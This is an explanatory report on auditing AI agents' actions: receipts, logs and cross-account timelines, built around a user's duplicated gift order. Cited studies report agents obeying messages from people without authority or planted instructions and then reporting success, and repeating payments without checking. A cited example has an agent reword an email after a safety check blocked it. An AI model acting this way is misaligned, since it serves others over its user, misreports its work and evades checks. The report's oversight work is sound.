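For purchases, Ana has both her bank's list and the agent's log, and she may need both. She can spot the duplicate payment in the bank's list, but the list doesn't show whether she asked for two gifts. That matters because she gave the agent the means to pay, so the bank could reasonably treat both payments as authorised, leaving her to argue with the shop or the agent's maker. The two orders are also the only consequential actions from that morning that her bank recorded. To check the appointment, the email and the edit against anything other than the agent's log, she would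 need the records kept by her calendar, email and document services.

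## Do people check sent folders, account histories and access logs?

Ana can check what her agent told her mother without opening the agent's log, because her email service kept a copy of the message in her sent folder. Many services keep such records automatically. Google lists people's searches, Amazon stores the commands they give its speakers, and health services in several countries log everyone who opens a patient's record. Surveys suggest that few people read these records regularly. They look when they are curious or when something seems wrong, and quite often they learn of the problem from someone else.

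### What the sent folder records

A log entry such as "emailed Mum about the dentist" would look the same whether the agent gave the right appointment time or the wrong one. The copy of the email in Ana's sent folder shows the time the agent gave, and she can find it in a program she opens every day. Her email service made the copy, so it doesn't depend on the agent's maker, although an agent with full access to her mailbox could delete it.

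The copy in the sent folder doesn't always show who wrote the message. The standard email format has a From field for the author and a Sender field for whoever transmits the message on the author's behalf. When a secretary sends a message for a manager, the manager's address goes in From and the secretary's in Sender. Some email programs then tell the recipient that the secretary sent it on the manager's behalf.

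The same fields could label an agent's email if the agent has its own address. If it signs in as Ana, the message carries only her name, and a month later she may not remember which of them wrote it. A separate address would solve this, as long as a copy still went to her sent folder.

### How people learn that someone else used their account

Studies of account hijacking give some idea of whether people notice messages they didn't write. *My religious aunt asked why I was trying to sell her viagra* (Shay, Ion and colleagues, 2014) surveyed 294 people in the US who used a personal email or social media account at least once a month, and 89 said that someone had broken into one of their accounts.

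Half of the 89 people found out because someone told them about something suspicious, such as a strange email or post. Thirty per cent noticed account activity that wasn't their own, 29 per cent heard from the company that ran the account, and 17 per cent found that their password no longer worked. Some people gave more than one answer.

Sixty per cent of the victims used these accounts every day, and 82 per cent used them at least once a week. But people mostly open their email to see what has arrived, and they can do that for months without looking at their sent mail.

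The survey can't show how well the sent folder itself reveals break-ins. It covered social media as well as email, and people who noticed strange activity may have seen it anywhere in the account. It also left out victims who never found out. When Shay and colleagues asked another 1,501 people their opening question, 16 per cent said someone had broken into one of their accounts, and 19 per cent didn't know whether anyone had.

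Friends and relatives are good at spotting messages that are out of character, as the aunt in the paper's title did, but they may find an agent's mistakes much harder to notice. If Ana's agent had sent her mother the wrong time for the dentist, her mother would have had no reason to question such an ordinary message.

Relying on recipients to notice also exposes them to harm. Bursztein, Benko and colleagues (2014), in *Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion*, studied account hijackings carried out by hand instead of with networks of infected computers. People in a victim's contact list were 36 times more likely to have their own accounts hijacked, according to Help Net Security's *While rare, manual account hijacking is more damaging*. An agent's mistaken email is unlikely to spread harm like that, but the recipient may act on it before anyone tells the sender.

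### Histories of searches and spoken commands

Google's My Activity page, which opened in 2016, looks more like an agent's log. It lists a user's searches, videos and map activity, with the time and device for each. Users can filter the list by date or service and delete entries. For *Are Privacy Dashboards Good for End Users?* (2021), Farke, Balash and colleagues recruited 153 people in the US who had used their Google accounts for more than three years. Only 36 per cent had ever visited the page.

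The participants then explored their own pages for two minutes. Judging by how far they scrolled, they passed about 100 entries on average, or little more than a second for each. A third said they were surprised by what they saw, and 76 per cent agreed that the page helped them understand what Google collects. Nobody had asked them to check whether each entry was right, and they could hardly have done so at that speed, but they did get an overall sense of what was there.

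Farke and colleagues also showed participants up to nine of their own entries and asked whether they remembered the activity. Ninety-two per cent remembered a search from the previous 12 days, but only 53 per cent remembered one from 18 months earlier. Only 65 per cent remembered a recent map entry, probably because Google's software had created some of these entries while the user was doing something else. Most entries in an agent's log are also created by software while the user is doing something else.

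After seeing the page, 40 per cent of people were less concerned about Google's data collection, 15 per cent were more concerned, and the rest hadn't changed their minds. The study had no comparison group, so something else about the survey may have contributed to these changes. Only 37 per cent planned to go back to review or delete entries. One participant wrote, "I have better things to do with my time, frankly." The researchers did not follow up to see how many people went back.

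An agent's log might reassure people in the same way. A long, tidy list of completed errands could make Ana trust her agent more even if she hadn't compared any of the entries with what she asked for.

Owners of smart speakers have a more practical reason to look at their history, because speakers often mishear them. *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users* (Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 116 owners of Amazon and Google speakers. Fifty-six per cent did not know about the web page where they could review their recordings and transcripts. Of the 51 who did know, two thirds had looked at it occasionally, and three looked regularly.

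In a YouGov survey, 63 per cent of owners correctly said that the maker stores their commands in its cloud, but fewer knew how to manage the recordings.

In Malkin's survey, most of the people who had looked at their history said they did so out of curiosity. Others had received a wrong answer and wanted to see what the speaker had heard, and one had been trying to remember the name of a song. After a wrong answer, the entry is easy to find because the user knows it is one of the latest. The transcript also shows whether the speaker misheard the request, in which case the user can repeat it more clearly. If the transcript is correct, repeating the request may not help.

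Malkin and colleagues also played participants randomly chosen recordings from their own histories. One participant was "kind of shocked" to hear their son's voice. More than one in ten of the recordings were accidental, capturing the television, background noise or speech that wasn't meant for the device. Forty-five per cent of participants wanted to delete at least one of the recordings they heard.

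Most of these people had never opened their history, yet they objected to some of the recordings in it as soon as they heard them. This is some evidence that checking a history helps, at least when somebody selects a few entries and asks about each one. The finding may not apply to an agent's log, where few entries are as easy to recognise as a child's voice.

Choosing which entries to show may matter more than showing all of them. In *Understanding and Improving Usability of Data Dashboards for Simplified Privacy Control*, a study of Google's voice assistant, participants were uncomfortable sharing 17.7 per cent of the items the assistant had collected. Google's My Activity page did not help long-time users manage their privacy effectively, but showing people even one sensitive item made such a page significantly more usable. The researchers then built software that picks out sensitive items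 automatically.

Curiosity was also the main motive in a smaller study, *Alexa, Are You Listening?* (Lau and colleagues, 2018), which interviewed 17 smart speaker users. Fifteen knew about the stored recordings. Eleven had used them to see what they had said or whether anything funny had happened, and only one had deleted any. One user checked what house sitters had asked the speaker. Another wanted to keep the recordings permanently because they included the user's young children.

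Three of these users took the recordings as evidence that the speaker stored only their commands. A person who had decided against buying a speaker doubted this, because the device might also be recording conversations and leaving them off the list. One in five participants in the My Activity study had a similar doubt about Google. A user can check the entries in a history but cannot tell from the history alone whether any are missing.

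### Logs of who opened a health record

Access logs are closer to agents' logs in that they list what other people did. Patients in Norway, Sweden, Denmark and Estonia can see who has opened their health records. In Norway the list is on the national health portal, Helsenorge, where patients can also read their hospital records.

*Patient Use and Experience With Online Access to Electronic Health Records* (Zanaboni, Kummervold and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 1,037 people who had opened their hospital records through an online portal. Twenty-nine per cent opened them regularly, and another 29 per cent when they needed to. Of those who had documents online, 64 per cent used them to prepare for an appointment or a hospital stay.

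The health portals themselves are busy. Norway's roughly 5.4 million residents logged in to Helsenorge 8.1 million times in February 2022, according to *The NORDeHEALTH 2022 Patient Survey*. Estonians logged in to their record portal more than 7.7 million times in 2023, or about five times each, according to *Health Portal*, a page from Tervisekassa, the country's health insurance fund.

None of these figures measures how many people opened the access log. Someone could sign in every month for test results without noticing it. In the Norwegian survey, some users suggested in comments that the log be made easier to retrieve, so at least a few people wanted it.

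Patients who read the medical record itself do find mistakes. In *Health Professionals' Experience with Patients Accessing Their Electronic Health Records*, Johansen, Kummervold and colleagues (2019) surveyed staff at four hospitals in northern Norway a year after patients there gained online access. Patients or relatives had told a quarter of the 125 administrative staff and 15 per cent of the 332 health professionals about errors or missing information. One patient told Zanaboni and colleagues that reading psychiatric notes between visits made it possible to clear up misunderstandings at the next one.

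Patients can spot these errors because they know their own symptoms and what they told the doctor, but they know much less about why a particular person opened their file. *Understanding Patients' Experiences of Digital Ethics in a Digitalised Healthcare System* describes a patient who saw that a health worker other than their dietitian had opened some old reports. The patient couldn't understand why and felt uncomfortable.

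Staff may open a record for reasons that would not occur to a patient. Some of the Norwegian hospital staff said they often opened other patients' records to look for similar symptoms, to use as templates or to teach, and they worried that patients would question their motives. Doctors in Sweden had similar worries, and one interviewed for *The Record is Our Work Tool!* asked, "Is the patient supposed to act as the police?" A patient who sees only a name and a time cannot tell whether a doctor was preparing a lesson or looking up a neighbour.

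Region Stockholm's *Gemensam rutin för utlämning av loggar* (2025), the region's procedure for releasing logs, requires the information given to patients to show which care unit opened their record and when, in a form that lets them assess whether the access was justified. But raw log entries can be very technical. According to a patient guide from Region Skåne, in southern Sweden, each entry repeats the patient's name and identity number, records whether the user opened or closed a tool in the records system, and names the tool. Patients who understand these entries will know which tool someone opened, but they may still not know why.

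Since 2017, people have been able to log in to Estonia's state portal and use its Data Tracker to see who has requested their data and why, according to e-Estonia. The tracker covers government databases as well as health insurance, but not every database is included, because each owner has to connect its own system (Estonian Information System Authority, *Data tracker*).

Even a complete log can be hard to use. The access log in *IoT2Wallets*, a prototype for sharing health data, had no missing entries when checked against a separate record of requests. Twenty health professionals then tried the system and gave it a good overall score for usability, but their most common concern was that a particular past access was hard to find in the log.

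### When somebody else does the checking

An access log might be useful even if few patients read it. According to the e-Governance Academy, an Estonian organisation, Estonian officials know that citizens can check the Data Tracker, which makes casual misuse harder. The penalties are modest, typically up to €100. A log may not have this effect on an AI agent, which may make the same mistake whether or not anyone is likely to read about it, but the log could still make the company behind the agent more careful.

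Denmark supplements patients' own checks with notifications and audits. If a GP or specialist opens the record of someone they aren't treating, the patient receives a letter. According to *Nationwide citizen access to their health data*, the system identifies treatment from hospital admissions, payments to GPs and referrals to specialists. Auditors also examine a random sample of log files and find a small number of abuses every year, a few of them serious enough to lead to a sentence.

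The Danish system compares the log with separate evidence that the doctor had a reason to look. An agent company could compare each action with what the user asked for, which would catch Ana's second gift. This would be harder than in Denmark, because people give agents instructions in ordinary language and often leave out what seems obvious, such as keeping the bus time.

### What leads people to look

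Sent folders, activity histories and access logs differ in several ways that could affect how much people use them. Researchers have measured only some of these differences.

| | Sent folder | Search and speaker histories | Health access logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do people know about it? | No figure; probably almost everyone who uses email | 44% knew of the speaker page in the survey by Malkin and colleagues; 15 of 17 users knew of the recordings in the study by Lau and colleagues | No figure |
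| Where is it? | In the email program | On a separate web page or in a companion app | Usually behind a log-in to a health or state portal |
| Can people understand an entry? | No figure; they can read the whole message | They often recognise recent activity, but remember less of it over time | Some entries are technical or give no reason for the access |
| Why do people look? | No figure; a query from a recipient is a likely reason | Curiosity, or a wrong answer from the speaker | No figure; some patients want to know who has seen their data |

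The best-supported difference is in awareness. More than half of the speaker owners in Malkin's survey didn't know their history page existed. Among those who did, nearly three quarters had looked at it at least once. Telling the others about the page might not lead as many of them to look, since the people who already knew may have been more curious to begin with.

People probably look more often at a record in a program they already use, but none of these studies compared visits before and after moving a record from a separate page into such a program. The hijacking survey gives some reason to doubt that a convenient place is enough. Most of the victims used their accounts at least once a week, and half of them still learned of the break-in from somebody else.

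Ana's sent folder would be most useful after her mother rang to ask about a confusing email. Ana would know where to look and could read the message without a guide. To find out why the agent had written it, she would have to open the agent's log, which she might never have seen.

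## What should the receipt for one action contain?

A receipt can show the instructions Ana gave her agent next to the result, so she can tell a mistake from something she asked for. Her bank statement and sent folder aren't enough for this because they don't include the instructions. The receipt also has to be short, because Ana may have only a minute to read it before the shop dispatches the second gift.

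### The fields, and the reason for each

Regulation E governs receipts from US cash machines and card terminals. CFPB's *§ 1005.9 Receipts at electronic terminals; periodic statements* lists six items: the amount, the date, the type of transfer and account, a code for the account or card, the terminal's location, and the name of anyone else who pays or receives the money. In *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, Errico (2026) proposes a longer list for AI agents. AARM is a specification for software that intercepts each of an agent's actions, decides whether to allow it, and writes a signed receipt.

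A receipt should start with what the agent did and to what. "Made a purchase" describes both of Ana's orders, but she needs the item, the quantity and the shop. AARM requires the tool, the operation and its parameters (the details the agent filled in). *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a log without such details, which records that an agent called a database but omits the query and the data that came back.

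Regulation E requires only the calendar date, which is enough for someone standing at the machine. Ana also needs the time, because two orders a couple of minutes apart suggest that the agent resubmitted a form, while two orders a week apart might be deliberate.

An agent may have access to several accounts, so its receipt should show which card, mailbox or calendar it used. Similarly, under Regulation E, a customer who can reach two current accounts from one terminal must be able to see which one the money left. AARM also records the user, the agent and the login separately, which would help when an agent signs in as Ana and the shop's order history shows only her name.

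The receipt should quote the user's instruction, because agents also take instructions from other people. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, tested agents in simulated apps where a friend, relative or colleague sometimes wrote to the user asking for a change to the task. One such message suggested a different password from the one the user had chosen. In about half the runs where an agent read such a message, it did what the message asked and reported success. A receipt with only the agent's paraphrase, "changed your password as requested", would not show who made the request. If another person's message influenced the action, the receipt should identify that message too.

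The receipt needs a separate field for permission, since Ana can ask for a gift without saying how much the agent may spend without checking with her. AARM requires a record of the rule that allowed the action, the reason, and the name of anyone who approved it. Nian and colleagues show that if a log never records approvals, nobody can use it to check whether the agent followed a rule requiring approval, however many events it contains.

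The permission may also affect who pays. Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents* discusses the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law in force across most of the US. Under the act, a deal made by a person's software can bind that person. The user and a shop could agree on a spending limit for the agent. If the shop failed to apply the limit and the agent overspent, the user might have grounds to reverse the purchase. To argue this, the user would need a record of the limit and of whether the shop checked it.

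The next field is the result, as confirmed by the other party. Errico distinguishes an action's output, which is what the tool returns to the agent, from its effect on the outside world. For a purchase, the shop's order number is good evidence of the effect. For an email, the best confirmation may be that the mail server accepted the message, but that doesn't show that Ana's mother read it.

The receipt should show the action's cost, including fees and delivery, and a running total for the errand. Each of Ana's two orders cost the £40 she expected, so only the £80 total looks wrong.

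Ana also needs to know whether she can undo the action, and by when. AARM classifies effects as reversible, irreversible or cascading (setting off changes in other systems), but does not require the receipt to include the classification. Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, has published a standard for AI in consumer finance that includes a right to override what an AI system does on a person's behalf. One of its criteria is that users can undo actions or find a way to resolve the problem after an error. Ana can cancel only until dispatch, so the receipt should give that deadline. If the software cannot find the deadline, writing "ask the shop" is better than having the model guess.

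The last field gives contact details for complaints. Regulation E requires an address and telephone number on the monthly statement but not on the receipt, perhaps because a customer at a terminal already knows which bank or shop to ask. Ana may need contact details for both the shop, to get a refund, and the agent's maker, to complain about the mistake that made the refund necessary.

### Three models compared

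Nian and colleagues describe each step of an agent's work by its type, input, output, time and context, and ask whether a record preserves enough to reconstruct what happened. They don't prescribe a list of receipt fields, but the table shows their description beside the two lists.

| Field | Regulation E terminal receipt | AARM receipt | *Auditable Agents* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What, and to what | Type of transfer; other party's name | Tool, operation and parameters | Type, input and output |
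| When | Calendar date | Timestamp | Timestamp |
| Which account | Code of up to four characters is enough | User, login, agent and privileges | Chain from the software that acted back to the person who started it |
| Instruction | No | Original request, when available | Who started it; the wording only if it is in the input or context |
| Permission | No | Rule, decision, reason and any approver | Approval, as part of the context |
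| Confirmed result | No separate field | Result, and details of any error | Output |
| Cost | Amount | Only if it is among the parameters | Only if needed to reconstruct the effect |
| Undo and deadline | No | No | No |
| Where to complain | No; on the monthly statement | No | No |

AARM receipts suit an investigator who wasn't present for the action but has time to read about it. They must include the context accumulated up to the decision, which could run to pages after a long session. The Regulation E slip suits a customer who has just made the transaction and doesn't need to be reminded of what they wanted. An agent's user wasn't present either, so they need some context, but they have as little patience for reading as the customer.

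Under Regulation E, a terminal receipt is prima facie proof of a payment to another person, so it stands unless someone produces evidence against it. That would not help Ana much, since nobody disputes that she paid. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification for payments by agents, gives the payment and the purchase separate mandates, or authorisations, and separate receipts. The mandates can serve as evidence in a dispute. If Ana's mandate covered one gift, she could cite it as evidence that she had not authorised two orders.

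### Measuring what a record preserves

Nian and colleagues use two measures to separate missing actions from missing details. The *action coverage rate* (ACR) is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record at all:

ACR = relevant actions with at least one detail in the record ÷ all relevant actions

*Record fidelity* (RF) applies only to the actions that do appear. For each one, it takes the share of the necessary details that the record preserves, and then averages those shares:

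RF = sum of (necessary details preserved ÷ necessary details) for each recorded action ÷ number of recorded actions

The necessary details are the smallest set from which someone could reconstruct the action's effect. If there were no relevant actions, both measures equal 1. If there were relevant actions but the record contains none of them, RF is 0.

Ana's agent took five consequential actions. A reasonable list of necessary details would be:

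- for the appointment, the dentist, the old time and the new time
- for the email, the recipient and the text
- for each of the two orders, the shop, the item, the price and the order number
- for the edit, the document, the text added and the text removed

Suppose a basic log names only the dentist, Ana's mother, the shop (twice) and the document. All five actions appear, so ACR is 5 ÷ 5 = 1. RF is (1/3 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/3) ÷ 5 = 0.33.

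| Record of Ana's morning | ACR | RF |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's closing message, which names the dentist, her mother, the gift and the document | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Basic log | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Detailed log that lacks only the text removed from the document | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Receipts with every necessary detail | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The closing message has a slightly higher RF than the basic log even though it leaves out an order, because RF doesn't count actions that are missing altogether. A company that published only its RF could improve it by dropping its worst entries.

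The detailed log scores 0.93 and lacks only the time of the airport bus. The score is an average that gives every detail the same weight, so a log can score high while missing the most important one. The score also depends on who lists the necessary details. Nian and colleagues let each deployment choose which actions are relevant, and a company that didn't count removed text as necessary would give the same log a perfect score.

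ACR is also hard to measure in practice, because the true number of actions has to come from somewhere other than the record being tested. A company could run its agent in a test environment where it controls every app and can count the changes. For real errands, it would need to check the record against the shop's orders or the user's mailbox.

### Comparing the request, the calls and the changes

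A log could score 1 on both measures even if it records a morning when Ana bought two gifts by mistake. Finding the mistake requires comparing the actions with what she wanted and with what happened in her accounts.

Lia and Dipta's experiment shows how often agents make this kind of mistake and how such a comparison can reveal it. They created up to six versions of each of 618 tasks in nine simulated apps, including imitations of Amazon, Gmail and Venmo. One version was the ordinary task, and others each added a single hazard: a message from someone with no authority to change the task, a planted instruction to do something unrelated, a request that required changes in an app outside the task, or an error that didn't reveal whether a call had worked. The last version combined every hazard that fitted the task. Across 16 models, the average success rate fell from 69.5 per cent on the ordinary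 tasks to 31.3 per cent with the hazards combined.

The ambiguous error is the closest to Ana's slow confirmation page. Agents that received it could retry, stop, or check whether the call had taken effect, and only checking was always right. On average, they handled it wrongly in about half the runs, nearly always by repeating a call without checking. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did so in about 12 per cent of runs, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 77.5 per cent. Many repeats did no harm because the app refused them, but in 41 per cent of the mishandled runs the action took effect twice. The researchers planted the error in all these runs, so the figures don't show how often duplicates occur in ordinary use.

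In one task, Claude Sonnet 5 had to send $200 to each of eight coworkers. The first payment, to Alex, went through but returned an error. On one attempt, the agent checked its past payments, found the one to Alex and moved on. On another, it paid Alex again, which emptied the account, so it had to charge the last payment to the user's card. Both attempts passed the task's automatic test, which checked that each coworker received a payment and that every payment was for $200. Ana's two orders would pass the same kind of test, because each is correct by itself.

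Lia and Dipta had built software to detect such failures, and used two AI models to check its verdicts on 200 runs. Each model received the user's request, the agent's instructions, the full run, a numbered list of the calls that could have changed an account, a list of what had changed by the end, and the calls that successful runs had made. These inputs did not show which calls had taken effect despite returning an error, so the models had to infer it using a simple rule. If there were more new records of some type than the successful calls explained, a call that returned an error must have worked.

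Both models agreed with the software in all 45 cases about a mishandled error, and in at least 95 per cent of all comparisons. The models could read the full run, so the result doesn't prove that the three lists would have been enough by themselves.

For Ana's purchase, the lists are short. The right-hand column changes one fact, to show what the list of changes adds.

| | What happened | If the first order had returned an error |
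|---|---|---|
| Request | One gift | One gift |
| Calls | Two orders, both successful | One failed order, one successful order |
| Changes | Two orders at the shop, £80 spent | Two orders at the shop, £80 spent |

In the actual case, comparing the request with the calls exposes the duplicate. In the altered case, the calls look like a failure followed by a successful retry, which a careful agent might produce. Only the shop's list of orders or the bank's list of payments shows that both attempts went through.

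In the experiment, the software had access to every change in every app. An agent's maker can't look inside a shop's database, but the agent can open Ana's order history after each purchase and count the orders, as it should also do before retrying a purchase.

### The gift purchase written out twice

The machine entry below records Ana's second order, with the fields AARM requires. The details are invented. The gift is a scarf, and Ana lets her agent spend up to £50 per order without asking her.

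```
action:     tool: shop_web   operation: place_order
            parameters: {sku: EG-20417, qty: 1, total: 40.00,
                         currency: GBP, card: card_02}
            timestamp: 2026-12-01T08:16:09Z
context:    session: s_7f31c
            original_request: "Buy Leila the blue scarf, £40"
            prior_actions: [place_order EG-20417 08:14:02Z]
identity:   human: ana   service: shop_login_ana   agent: agent_3
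            scope: purchase <= 50.00 per order
decision:   ALLOW   policy: order_limit   reason: 40.00 <= 50.00
approval:   none
deferral:   none
outcome:    success   order_id: A-55192   error: none
signature:  9c1e04...
```

A receipt for Ana could look like this:

| Second order for the same item in two minutes | |
|---|---|
| What | Bought 1 blue scarf from Example Gifts |
| When | Tuesday 1 December 2026, 8.16 am; the earlier order was at 8.14 am |
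| Account | Your Example Gifts account, paid with your Visa card ending 4417 |
| Your instruction | "Buy Leila the blue scarf, £40" |
| Permission | Within your limit of £50 per order, so the agent did not ask you |
| Confirmed by the shop | Yes, order A-55192 |
| Cost | £40.00 including delivery; £80.00 so far for this errand |
| Undo | Cancel free of charge until dispatch, expected at 2 pm today |
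| Problems | Example Gifts for this order; the agent's maker for the agent's mistake |

The software needs the cancellation deadline, the contacts and the last digits of the card, which are all missing from the machine entry. It could take the deadline from the shop's confirmation page or email, but only if it saves that page at the time.

The software adds the heading because the item, session and shop all match an order from two minutes earlier. It doesn't call the order a mistake, because some people do want two scarves, and deciding what an instruction meant would make the receipt depend on the model's judgement again. Ana can read her own words a few lines below and decide for herself.

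The permission line also shows that the £50 limit applied to each order, so the agent spent £80 in total without breaking it. After seeing this, Ana might set a limit for the whole errand instead.

### Failed, refused and repeated actions

Failed actions need receipts too. If Ana's agent tries and fails to book a dentist appointment, she can't see that it failed and might turn up anyway. Regulation E doesn't require a bank to provide a receipt when a transfer doesn't go through, for instance because the ATM is out of cash, but in that case the customer can see that no money came out.

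docs.rs' *a2a-ap2 0.2.0*, the documentation for a software library for agent payments, gives each payment receipt a status of success, error or failure, and includes a field for explaining a failure in readable language. A consumer receipt also needs a plain way to state that the outcome is unknown: "The shop has not confirmed this order. It may have gone through." Once the agent has checked, the software should update that receipt instead of issuing an unrelated one.

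AARM requires receipts for actions that the software blocks or postpones, and a follow-up once it decides whether to allow a postponed action. Nian and colleagues show why this matters with the example of an agent that sends an email after reading customer records. The log omits that a safety check blocked the agent's first version, that the agent reworded it, and that a person approved the new text. Without a record of those steps, a reader of the log can't tell whether the email was routine or an attempt to get round the check.

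The receipt for an action that succeeded after blocked attempts should mention those attempts, but most users don't need a separate message about each one. The receipt for a repeated action should likewise mention the earlier action. If the receipt for Ana's second order links to the first, she doesn't have to notice two similar entries in a long list and work out how they are related.

### Reading a file

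When an agent reads a file, the receipt has to come entirely from the software around the agent, because no shop issues an order number and no balance changes. Several fields are empty. Nobody can undo a read, although Ana could remove the agent's access to the folder.

Even so, a read can matter because of what follows it. Errico gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read customer records and send email, and does one after the other. Each action complies with the rules, but together they may leak private data. A record of reads also helps explain mistakes. If the agent took the wrong appointment time from an old email, Ana will want to know which email it used.

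Reads are too common for each to have its own receipt. When Lia and Dipta's tests included a request for changes outside the task, agents read from apps the task didn't need in 76 per cent of runs. It is better to list a read on the receipt of the action it led to, in a line such as "Used: email from the dentist, 28 November". Reads that led to no action can stay in the activity log, except reads from sensitive places such as health or password files.

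The line should identify the file without copying its contents. Otherwise, the receipts would become a second store of Ana's private documents. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed records can conflict with laws that require collecting as little personal data as possible, but they offer no tested way to reconcile the two.

### Bundling small actions

The original versions of Lia and Dipta's tasks took between 7 and 649 calls, with a median of 27. Few users would want 27 receipts for one task, so the software has to group some actions.

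Regulation E allows a bank to put several transfers made at the same time on one receipt, and requires no receipt for transfers of $15 or less. A threshold like that is risky for an agent, which could make twenty purchases of $14 in a morning and spend $280 without producing a receipt. The agent can combine small payments on one receipt if it states how many there were and their total.

Money is also a poor guide to how much an email or a deletion matters. Lia and Dipta sort requests into three levels: those that move money or send out passwords, those that send something to another person or delete data, and those that make reversible changes affecting only the user, such as a new setting. The level depends on the type of call, so software can look it up in a fixed table without using the model. An agent's maker could give each action in the two more serious levels its own receipt and list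 the reversible changes on a single receipt, with one line for each.

The heading of a bundle should come from what happened, such as "2 orders, £80", not from the errand's name.

A table of call types would still miss the lost bus time, because the agent deleted it in what looks like a minor document edit. Before bundling an edit, the software should check whether the edit removed any text and, if so, give it its own receipt showing the deleted words.

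## How can actions across many accounts be shown on one timeline?

Ana's errands left records in six places: her agent's log, the dentist's booking system, her email, the shop, her bank, and the service that stores the travel document. A timeline gathers these records into one list and combines those that describe the same event. Matching records is difficult because the companies share no reference number and their clocks may differ. The list is also a detailed account of Ana's private life, so it matters who can read it and how long it is kept.

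### Collecting and matching the records

The software first needs a list of the places where the agent can act. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that the basic compliance task for a company providing an agent is to make a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. Timeline software could use the same inventory to identify which services to check. Some services let other programs read a customer's history directly. For the rest, the software may have to rely on confirmation emails or a file that Ana downloads herself.

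Suppose it finds 14 records:

- five in the agent's log, one for each consequential action
- one at the dentist, for the changed booking
- one in Ana's sent folder
- three at the shop, for two orders and a payment card saved to Ana's account
- two at the bank, for payments of £40 each
- two at the document service, for the agent's edit and for a packing list that Ana added from her phone before the agent started

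The next step is to find the records that belong to the same errand. An article on Stuff, a technology site, proposes a task reference that would be attached to each of the agent's requests and appear in the records of every company involved. Its author, who teaches AI at the University of the Cumberlands, had used years of data-breach records to follow organisations over time. When an organisation's identifier changed or failed to match, its history split into several incomplete histories. Engineers already use a similar reference, called a trace identifier, to follow one operation across services.

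Ana's agent would need a separate reference for each errand, because one reference for the whole morning would not distinguish the gift from the dentist. Both scarf orders would carry the gift's reference, and each would also need its own identifier.

If the shop and the bank don't store a task reference, the software has to use weaker clues to match records. The shop gave the agent an order number, so that number appears in the shop's records and the agent's. The bank has only the payee, the amount and the time. Two £40 payments to Example Gifts clearly correspond to two £40 orders, but the software may have to guess which payment belongs to which order, and it should label the match as a guess.

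### Putting the clocks in order

Suppose the clock in the dentist's booking system is fast. The system records the new appointment at 08:14:22, while the email to Ana's mother went out at 08:12:45. When the records are sorted by these times, the agent appears to have told Ana's mother about the appointment before booking it.

The software can correct this using the agent's log. The agent sent its request to the dentist at 08:11:20 and received the confirmation at 08:11:24, so the booking must have changed between those times. The dentist's clock is therefore between 2 minutes 58 seconds and 3 minutes 2 seconds fast. The software can move the entry back by three minutes, which puts the appointment before the email. It should keep the original time too, in case anyone questions the correction.

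A single timeline works only if each service records events when they happen. A bank may enter a card payment a day or more after the purchase. If the statement gives only the date, the software should write "time not recorded" instead of placing the payment at midnight, where it would seem to come before the order. The software must also convert every time to one time zone, or a hotel abroad could appear to confirm a booking before the agent asked for it.

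### Merging duplicates without hiding a mistake

Each scarf order now appears three times, in the agent's log, the shop's records and the bank's. Ana needs one line per order, with the three sources listed beside it.

If the software merged all records with the same shop, item and price within five minutes, Ana would see a single order for £40, which would hide the agent's mistake. A safer rule is to merge such records when they come from different sources, but to merge two from the same source only if they share an identifier. The shop's list has two order numbers, so the timeline keeps two orders. If the shop sent two emails about one order number, the software could safely merge them.

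### Who acted, and who recorded it

The agent signed in to the document service as Ana, so the service lists both edits under her name. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post about agents and identity, warns that people commonly share their login details with agents, which may make it hard for companies to tell the agent from the person. The post also mentions early-stage work on credentials that would belong to an agent but be tied to its user's identity.

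For now, the software can compare the two edits with the agent's log. One matches a tool call at 08:18, so the agent made it. The other has no match, so "Ana's account, not in the agent's log" is a safer label than "Ana". An edit by an intruder would look the same, as would an edit by the agent that was missing from the log.

The saved payment card has no matching entry in the agent's log either. Perhaps the checkout page had a box that was already ticked, and the agent missed it when submitting the form. The log would then include the order but not the saved card. The software cannot determine the reason, but it can show Ana that the shop saved her card while the agent was working there, and she can decide whether to remove it.

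Flagging every unmatched record would make this one hard to find among the records of Ana's own shopping and email. The software could instead flag only records made while the agent was using the account. This would flag the card but not the packing list. It would also miss an intruder who used the account in the afternoon, when the agent wasn't using it, so Ana would still need the service's security alerts.

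If the agent's log shows an order but no matching record has come from the shop, the order may have failed, or the shop's record may not have arrived yet. The software should wait for the usual delay to pass before it raises an alarm. Matching records cannot reveal an action that neither the agent nor the shop recorded.

The 14 records become seven lines:

| Time | What happened | Who acted | Who recorded it |
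|---|---|---|---|
| 08:05 | Packing list added to the travel document | Ana's account; not in the agent's log | Document service |
| 08:11 | Dental appointment moved | Agent | Agent's log, dentist |
| 08:12 | Email sent to Ana's mother | Agent | Agent's log, email service |
| 08:14 | Blue scarf ordered, £40 | Agent | Agent's log, shop, bank |
| **08:14** | **Payment card saved to the shop account** | **Unclear** | **Shop only** |
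| 08:16 | Blue scarf ordered, £40 | Agent | Agent's log, shop, bank |
| 08:18 | Travel document edited | Agent | Agent's log, document service |

The last line still gives no sign that the bus time has gone.

### Four ways to arrange the list

Ana's log has seven lines, which fit on a phone screen in any order. After a month of errands, it will be too long to fit, and the order of its entries will determine what she sees first.

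| Arranged by | Question it answers quickly | What it makes harder to see |
|---|---|---|
| Time | What happened just before this? | Single errands, if the agent works on several at once |
| Task | Did the agent do what I asked? | Events that belong to no errand |
| Account | What did the agent do in my email? | Errands that cross accounts |
| Consequence | What do I need to deal with now? | Mistakes in actions that look minor |

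Sorting by time helps readers trace causes. For example, the saved card appears next to the first order, which suggests where it came from. Grouping by task makes the duplicate order easiest to spot, because Ana's request for one gift appears above two orders and a total of £80. This view needs a separate group for the saved card, such as "not part of any errand", or the software might leave it out.

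Arranging the list by account helps when Ana wants to disconnect an app, or when a shop announces that thieves have stolen its customers' passwords. But it puts the orders under the shop and the payments under the bank, with nothing linking each order to its payment.

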